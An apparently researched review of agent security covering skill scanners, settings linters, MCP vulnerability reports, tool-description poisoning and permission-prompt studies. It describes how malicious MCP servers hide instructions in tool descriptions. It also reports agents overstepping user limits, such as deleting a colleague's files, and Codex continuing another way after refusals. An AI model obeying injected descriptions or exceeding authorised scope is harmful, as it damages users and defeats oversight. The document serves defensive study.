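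Users get similar advice about skills that pass. ClawHub's *Senior Security* page describes a skill that all 64 antivirus engines rated clean and that showed no sign of hidden behaviour. The page still advises users to review the bundled scripts and check that any keys in the examples aren't real. K-Dense, a company that publishes skills for scientists, tells users to read the instructions and every script before installing. In its library, the median instruction file is 285 lines long, and 105 of the 163 skills have extra files in a scripts folder. The advice is sound, but few people are likely to follow it for every skill they install.

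K-Dense also offers the best-documented example of a publisher responding to flags. K-Dense (2026) announced in April that it was scanning its library with Cisco's scanner and publishing the results. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scan of 24 August rated 147 of the 163 skills safe and produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. These rules fire when a skill both reads a stored setting and contacts the internet, the same pattern as with ClawCall.

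K-Dense publishes a document explaining why it disputes this whole class of findings. The document covers a July scan that produced 817 findings, 33 of them critical. K-Dense concluded that none of the critical findings were valid, but it accepted one finding from a related rule and fixed the problem. It had not yet triaged the new findings in the August scan.

An earlier scan, Cult of Claude's *Security Scan Report* (2026), shows that only 100 of 134 skills were rated safe in April. By August, the share rated safe had risen from 75% to 90%, and findings rated high had fallen from 50 to nine. K-Dense may have fixed many problems, but a change in the scanner or its language model could have had the same effect.

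A public explanation is much better than silent suppression because users can check the reasoning. Dismissing a class of findings is still risky when thieves use the same pattern. Credential theft was the main aim of 35 of the 82 disguised malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed. At least 28 of the skills in K-Dense's library name someone else as their author. If one of those contributors added a skill that stole keys, the warning could look exactly like the ones K-Dense has already dismissed.

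Publishers also can't fix every copy of their work. In February, Snyk's *Security Audit* (2026) on Skills.sh gave a critical rating to a third party's copy of a K-Dense skill. One line instructed the agent to recommend K-Dense's platform to users, and Snyk treated it as a hidden instruction. K-Dense could delete the line from the original, but the copy would keep it until the copy's owner deleted it too.

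Beyond this one library, very little is known about who acts on scanner warnings. There appears to be no published figure for how many people install a skill after seeing a warning, or for how often publishers fix what scanners flag. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) lists user studies of trust as future work. It also reports that 17.3% of the skills it had listed disappeared before the researchers could analyse them. They suspect many were malicious, but nobody knows how many disappeared because of a warning.

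Installation counts are only weak evidence of whether users avoid flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installs on Skills.sh, compared with 19% of all skills there. If most users avoided flagged skills, the gap would probably be wider. But many installs may have come before the flag, and Snyk warns that publishers can inflate download counts. Users may also never see the warning. Skills.sh lists a skill once somebody installs it through a command-line tool, so the first person to install it can't have seen an audit there.

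ClawHub publishes version histories, download counts and scan results. Researchers could take regular snapshots of these to test whether downloads fall after a flag appears and whether the publisher's next version removes the flagged lines.

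## Linters for agent settings and reports to MCP server maintainers

Skill marketplace scanners check other people's add-ons, but developers can also scan their own projects, where settings files specify which MCP servers an agent starts and which commands it may run without asking. Nobody seems to have published how often developers fix the problems these linters find. The closest evidence is a large scan that counted risky settings but not fixes, and studies of how maintainers responded to reports of vulnerabilities in MCP servers.

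### A scan of 3,171 repositories

In September 2026, Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat and Ben-Gurion University used a linter to scan 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were "setups", which combine at least two kinds of agent file, such as skills and MCP server settings. The linter found at least one of three security exposures in 409 setups (15.4%).

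The most common exposure was an unpinned MCP package, meaning a server package with no fixed version. For example, a settings file might start a server with `npx -y @scope/server`, which downloads the package and runs it without asking for confirmation. Because the command names no version, an attacker who took over the package could get malicious code into the next installation. Writing `@scope/server@1.4.2` fixes the version, although the package's dependencies may still change. After pinning, the project also stops receiving security fixes to the package until somebody updates the version number.

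A broad execution grant is a permission like `Bash(python:*)`, or one that covers all shell commands. Skills can contain similar permissions. In Claude Code, they apply once the agent uses the skill and lapse at the user's next message.

| Exposure | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpinned MCP package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad execution grant in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
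| Broad permission in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

These rates don't describe agent projects in general, because Kapner and colleagues found repositories through channels that favour projects advertising their agent tools and left out projects with few agent files.

They had started with 31 rules, which flagged 678 setups (25.5%). They kept six, covering the three exposures and three errors in how files were written. To qualify, a rule needed at least 50 findings, near-perfect agreement between the linter and a second program, and a low rejection rate on review. The six rules flagged 475 setups (17.9%) in the final count. Most of the reduction came from dropping rules, as reviewing the remaining findings in context removed only 13 setups.

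Some useful-sounding checks performed poorly. A check for references to missing files flagged 33% of setups, but 42 of 112 sampled alerts concerned files that the agent was supposed to create later. A check for stolen credentials flagged six repositories, all incorrectly. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it, as the ClawCall skill does.

### The 62 withdrawn findings

The original results also counted permissions such as `Bash(find *)` as broad grants. The `find` command searches for files, but some of its options delete the files or run another program on them, so the linter's makers assumed that the permission let an agent run anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, Claude Code doesn't let a rule like this approve those options, so in manual mode the user still gets a prompt.

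Kapner and colleagues withdrew 62 findings, 36 in settings files and 26 in skills. The 36 in settings files were more than a fifth of the 161 broad grants the linter had reported there.

The team had already checked the linter with a separate program that downloaded the flagged repositories again and reapplied the rules. It confirmed 98.7% of the findings it could decide, including the ones about `find`. But the team had written both programs with the same mistaken idea of what Claude Code allows, so comparing their results could reveal programming errors but not that mistake.

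One of the researchers reviewed the findings by hand, grouped by repository and rule, and probably missed the mistake too. Going by the published percentages, this reviewer disagreed with only about four of the 586 groups that the two programs had agreed on. The `find` mistake accounted for 17 groups, so the reviewer must have accepted most of them.

A developer who removed `Bash(find *)` because of the finding would have gained almost nothing. Claude Code already runs ordinary `find` searches without prompting, and it prompts for approval of the dangerous options whether or not the rule is there. If the developer had checked the documentation first, they would have learned that the linter was wrong and might reasonably have trusted its next warning less.

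The linter can also miss risky permissions. Kapner and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out some permissions for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. According to Anthropic, `Bash(git * main)` looks fairly narrow but allows an option that makes Git run another program. Claude Code warns about such rules when it starts.

A setting's meaning can also change between versions. For example, one setting turns off nearly all permission prompts, but Claude Code has ignored it in a project's own files since version 2.1.257. A linter that still flags it there gives users of newer versions a false warning. Kapner and colleagues recommend testing each rule against the documented behaviour of particular versions, including the exceptions.

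### When the reviewers disagree

Some findings depended on context; for example, a flagged file might be a template that nobody runs. Kapner and colleagues gave 158 disputed groups of such findings to an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1. Its verdicts matched the human reviewer's on 70.7% of the 157 groups compared.

That sounds better than it is, because two reviewers who both accept most findings will often agree by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

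kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two raters agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. The kappa here was 0.23, which implies that chance would have produced about 62% agreement. The model and the reviewer agreed more often than that, but by less than a quarter of the gap between 62% and full agreement. The reviewer belonged to the research team and nobody else judged the cases, so the figure doesn't show whether the model or the reviewer was right more often.

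The disputes hardly affect the main results, since rejecting every disputed finding would have lowered the total from 475 setups to 474. They matter more to a developer deciding about a single warning. As the `find` case shows, that developer should check the documentation to see what the line permits. Whether the line needs changing depends on the agent's surroundings, and the developer usually has more information about those than the linter or a model reading a few files. A good report would therefore show the line, link to the documentation that explains it and name the version that the explanation applies to.

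### Do developers fix their settings?

Kapner and colleagues did not ask maintainers about the findings or check whether anyone fixed them. Some developers would leave a correct finding alone on purpose. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes Claude Code asking for the fourteenth time, in the middle of a software release, to run a command that reads logs. It favours "deliberate broad shell access" for experienced developers. A linter would be right to report that access, but the report would probably not lead the developer to change the setting.

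Public discussions show little concern about agent settings. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined 100 instruction files for coding agents and the 383 pull requests linked to them. Only 17 had a relevant discussion, and only two of those discussions were about a problem with the configuration. But developers can fix a file without discussing it, and the study did not send them any warnings.

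*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) tested a linter that checks server setup scripts for problems such as hard-coded passwords and unencrypted connections. Its average precision was at least 90% on scripts that people had labelled by hand. When the researchers sent findings to projects as bug reports, only 9.4% got a response, though most people who replied agreed with the finding. The projects hadn't asked for these reports, and some may no longer have had an active maintainer. Even so, this is the closest precedent for sending a settings linter's findings to strangers.

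### Confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers

Maintainers respond far more often when someone has confirmed the problem. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked the responses to 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In most cases, the server passed input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly.

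| Maintainers' response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed or reduced the problem as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed or reduced the problem as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Answered but did not fix it | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not answer | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers responded to 94% of the reports and attempted a repair for 77%. Four of the 41 repairs left the vulnerability exploitable, so 70% of the reports led to a working repair. In one case, a user pointed out that the new check had the same weaknesses as the project it was copied from.

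Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. Unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code in three files. Users are protected only once they install the new version, which can take longer if they have pinned the old one.

The sample probably makes maintainers look more responsive than they are. Shi and colleagues took 35 of the cases from a national vulnerability database and the other 18 from the discussion pages of 100 popular projects. Problems reported to obscure or abandoned projects are less likely to appear in either place.

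*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) covers a wider range of servers, including many run by individual developers. Padilla, an independent security researcher, tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and filed 68 security advisories. As of the August account, 19 were public and 49 were still under an embargo that gives maintainers 90 days to respond before publication. An advisory can become public when the maintainer acknowledges it or when the 90 days run out, so the 19 public advisories are not a count of repairs.

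Padilla has not yet published response rates. Early impressions are mixed. Some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running. Many projects had no security contact.

It can be hard to tell whether a server has been fixed. Of 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (42%) were unreachable three days later. Some owners may have shut down a vulnerable server for good, but others may have moved the same code to a new address. Counting every problem that disappears as a repair, as Facebook does with findings in code review, would be misleading here.

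### From a confirmed report to raw linter output

A 94% response rate to confirmed reports is weak evidence of how people would respond to a linter's unfiltered findings. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis tools on 222 popular Python MCP servers. The tools produced 15,962 findings in 191 of them, or about 84 per flagged server. Shi and colleagues' cases averaged just over one per server. At two minutes each, a maintainer would need nearly three hours just to read 84 findings.

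Many of those findings may not have been worth reading. The most common type, at 30%, was a missing check on whether a user is allowed to do something. That can be serious on a public server but may not matter on one that runs only on its user's own computer. Kumar and colleagues reported their findings to the owners but gave no response rate.

Scanners made for MCP servers also raise many false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports a test on 130 servers with a common class of vulnerability and 130 that two experts had judged free of it. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 (25%) of the clean ones. Another scanner flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the clean ones. If one server in 20 were vulnerable, about 95% of the servers that Cisco's scanner flagged would be clean. The test comes from the makers of a competing tool, which had discovered about half of the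 vulnerable servers. Some of the flags may also have concerned other real problems.

People who send confirmed reports sort most findings before the maintainer sees them. Shi and colleagues searched 100 projects for discussions that mentioned security or vulnerabilities and found 147, but only 18 contained an additional valid vulnerability report. Padilla's tools found weak authentication on 380 servers, and Padilla checked results by hand before filing the 68 advisories. Such an advisory gives the maintainer evidence that the problem is real, a person to reply to and often a publication date. Raw linter output usually has none of these. This difference also matters for bulk reports to open-source projects.

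The fix rate for linter findings could be well above 9.4%, though. Pinning a package or narrowing a permission usually means editing a line or two, while the average repair in Shi and colleagues' sample changed about 204 lines. Developers who choose to run a linter on their own project are also more likely to want its advice than strangers who get an unexpected bug report. But their fix rate is unlikely to come close to 77%, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities that maintainers tried to repair.

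### Whose job is the fix?

A recipient can also answer a report promptly but not fix the problem because they think someone else should. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) describe sending five reports to four organisations, which answered and rejected all five.

The reports mainly concerned the descriptions MCP servers give of their tools. An agent's model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. A server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli examined 12 ways of connecting a model to MCP servers, 11 of them through agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. None of the 12 deliberately checked the descriptions.

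The organisations gave different reasons for rejecting the reports:

- The maintainers of the official MCP software kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions "is host-side review of tool calls". The host is the application that runs the agent.
- LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It closed a second report, about skipped input checks, because the software was working as intended.
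- Microsoft said that an attacker "must already control the MCP server", and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet other people's servers as they would any outside service. It agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

The disagreement is about whether installing a server means trusting it. Microsoft's position is reasonable if a developer wrote the server or reviewed its code. It is weaker when people install servers from public registries or copy a colleague's settings, since few of them will have read the descriptions, let alone any later changes.

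Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording can also miss attacks and flag harmless tools, which is a practical reason for the frameworks not to do it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that stopped 20 of their 45 test attacks (44%). It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), six of them because they mentioned another tool by name. The 125 descriptions came from ten servers, so someone who installed all ten would get nearly one false warning per server.

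Detecting changes looks more promising. A framework could store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves the tool and warn if the text later changes. This requires no judgement about the wording, so it would be hard to get wrong. But it would also warn users after every legitimate update to a description, and Shaikh and Montaruli have not tested how people would respond.

For now, whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against the most resistant model and 49.7% against the least resistant. A linter can report that a framework passes descriptions along unchecked, but the developer can't easily change the framework. The remaining options are to remove the server, choose a more resistant model or review the agent's tool calls, which often means answering permission prompts.

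## Permission prompts in coding agents: what people approve

Unlike a linter's report, which can go unread for months, a permission prompt stops the agent until somebody answers. Every prompt therefore gets a response, though not necessarily a careful one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked users to approve actions as the agent worked.

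### The prompt and the ways around it

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A single task can produce dozens of prompts, and some are hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Codex. When a user asked it to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The user could also approve the script and stop further prompts about `sed -i`, the command that makes the edit. Short commands can be just as uninformative. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

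Users can avoid prompts by writing allow rules, clicking "don't ask again", or starting Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

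Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but it is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes a broad one. If they are only of those who wrote a rule, about half do. Either way, many people never see a prompt for some of the commands most worth checking.

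Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. Weak user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do (a few cases involved both). People rarely post about sessions that went well, so these reports can't show how often skipping prompts leads to problems.

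### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier article. The approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may be right. If 100 in every million actions are harmful, as in the earlier example of a checker, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.99% of requests, almost the same share as someone who approved every prompt without reading it.

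The actual approval rate is lower than both, so people probably refuse many harmless commands, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen an approach they dislike. The rate mostly reflects how often users are happy with what the agent proposes.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans that Claude Code presents before starting some tasks, 39% of which users reject. These rejections show that people don't approve everything, but they are little evidence of whether the same people would notice a dangerous command. A plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

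Developers can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises another study by Anthropic, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. A developer who lets commands through while watching the work may catch more mistakes than one who reads each command in isolation.

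### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A better test of attention is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

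The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed six that a person had blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
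| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

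This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a classifier in place. They might be less attentive if they believed software had already checked the command, or more attentive if the classifier handled most requests and they saw only a few prompts a day.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, so the 89% alone doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate given earlier comes from a separate set of tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier would also have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

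The drop in blocking, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, is harder to interpret. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late. Even with random positions, only long sessions could have had 50 prompts before the dangerous one. The testers in those sessions may have differed from the others, for example by approving requests faster from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

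Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat. A stronger design would give everyone the same number of prompts and randomly assign the dangerous command to an early or late position.

The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had no files to lose and could reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. They may not have known which commands were normal for the project. These factors would make them less likely to refuse than a developer at work, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more likely to refuse. Their experience also matters, and Anthropic describes them slightly differently in two places. The article calls them "paid professional testers", while its chart caption calls them "paid developers".

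The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a dangerous command on their own machines. The experiment is still good evidence that a prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, since 910 people approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An action can take one of three routes:

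- Tools that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do commands covered by a narrow allow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can usually review and reverse them through version control.
- A classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. The second stage reconsiders only the actions the first flagged, and reasons before deciding. Adding it cut the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

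Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Otherwise the agent could give it persuasive but bad reasons to approve something. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite a shared branch's history.

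If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Wang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that none of the 21 products they analyzed relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and they took this as support for keeping people involved. Their finding no longer describes the industry well, because Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code can now all use a model to approve actions on the user's behalf.

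### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

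These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them with serious harm, and the system flagged all 60. If it flagged 952 manual sessions in total and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or total sessions for either mode.

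Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does the most damage. In sessions with manual approval, a broad allow rule could have let a harmful command run without a prompt, so some of the 6.3% may not reflect a decision anyone made at the time. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much safer, or whether the mode caused the difference.

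### When nobody has stated the limits

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test than in Anthropic's own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. In each task the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves out something important, such as which files the agent may delete. The researchers compared each action with a list of permitted targets. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that affected targets not on the list, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test.

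Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Agents often got the same result by editing a file inside the project instead of running a command, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. The published rates imply that about 36% of the forbidden actions were such edits.

Of the actions the classifier did check, it blocked 29.7% of the forbidden ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones. Its decisions on these tasks were therefore almost unrelated to what the user had authorised.

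The two tests also used very different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so a person had noticed a problem in every case. AmPermBench's tasks are deliberately ambiguous. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in workload and don't regard the results as contradictory. Neither figure measures how often auto mode misses overstepping in everyday use, because the 17% leaves out cases that nobody noticed and the 81% comes from tasks that are probably much more ambiguous than usual.

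In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the checkers missed. They ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

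Of the 143 forbidden actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands. The researchers then added a sentence to each request listing the files, jobs or services the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Forbidden actions | Approved under the original request | Approved with the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
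| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because making a checker stricter normally reduces one and increases the other. The numbers for Claude Code are small and vary between runs. Its checker judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

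Stronger models did not solve the problem. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the checkers' models with more capable ones, Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers missed slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code's missed only one of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, it wrongly blocked 134, up from 23 with the original model.

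Clear limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. If an agent doesn't propose a forbidden action, neither the person nor the classifier has to catch it.

It is hard to get someone to write that sentence. The researchers took theirs from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always correct and complete. A user who forgets to say "only my files" in a request may also forget it in a rule. But the user knows whose files the agent may delete, which the classifier often can't know. A prompt that names the owner might help the user apply that knowledge, though the study did not test people.

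### Better approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people make better decisions when the permission prompt shows more information. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the final request shows that the file contains invoice rows.

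Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each participant saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
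| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that supported this. The participant had to decide whether sending the file was allowed.

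Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 on each screen.

Better decisions also took longer. At these speeds, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on them with the simplest screen and 55 minutes with the last one. Few people would keep spending that long if nearly every request were harmless.

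The study's main weakness, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, is that half of the requests were forbidden, so participants soon learned to expect trouble. If only one request in 1,000 were forbidden and people went on refusing 14% of permitted requests, as they did with the last screen, they would refuse about 140 permitted requests for every forbidden one that appeared. In practice they would probably become less suspicious and approve more of both kinds. A useful follow-up would test the same screens with rare violations and long sessions.

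Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block the violations it can identify and sending people only the uncertain cases. People would then see fewer prompts, each more likely to matter, so the extra 17 seconds might be worthwhile.

### Rules written in advance

If people decide poorly in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel, payments and personal data. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

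One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Overstepping actions approved when prompted | Average time on permissions |
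| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 seconds |
| Model checks first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46%) | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (67%) | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the fewest overstepping actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved actions one by one. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second group did not.

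Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the overstepping actions without stopping anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

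It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. Part of the difference could be selection, since participants who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain all of it, because even if the automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overstepping actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this.

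The study is limited as evidence about coding agents because nothing real was at stake and an action counted as "overstepping" if the task had not required it. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many users would welcome that call. But 17 of 23 also let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that approved each action individually, and that result is harder to dismiss.

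Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The four categories were also broad. A rule about all spending covers both the airport ride the user requested and the lounge pass they didn't, so participants may have seen "ask" as the only sensible choice. Narrower rules, for a particular recipient or amount, might have settled more decisions in advance. The limits that worked so well in the AmPermBench tasks were narrow, naming an owner, a component and a working environment.

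### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views about agents.

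About 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access. These answers support the idea that people approve familiar commands quickly because they have learned that those commands are harmless. But a dangerous command is therefore most likely to get through when it looks familiar, as `python3 setup.py` would.

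Volume and deadlines also affect how carefully people review requests. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. For example, a tool might offer to allow all Python commands after a developer has approved 30 of them. If the developer approved them carelessly out of fatigue, the offer would make that permission permanent through a `Bash(python:*)` rule, which a linter would then have to find.

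Refusals can be ambiguous too, because a user may object only to the command or to the whole approach, and most prompts don't let them say which. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

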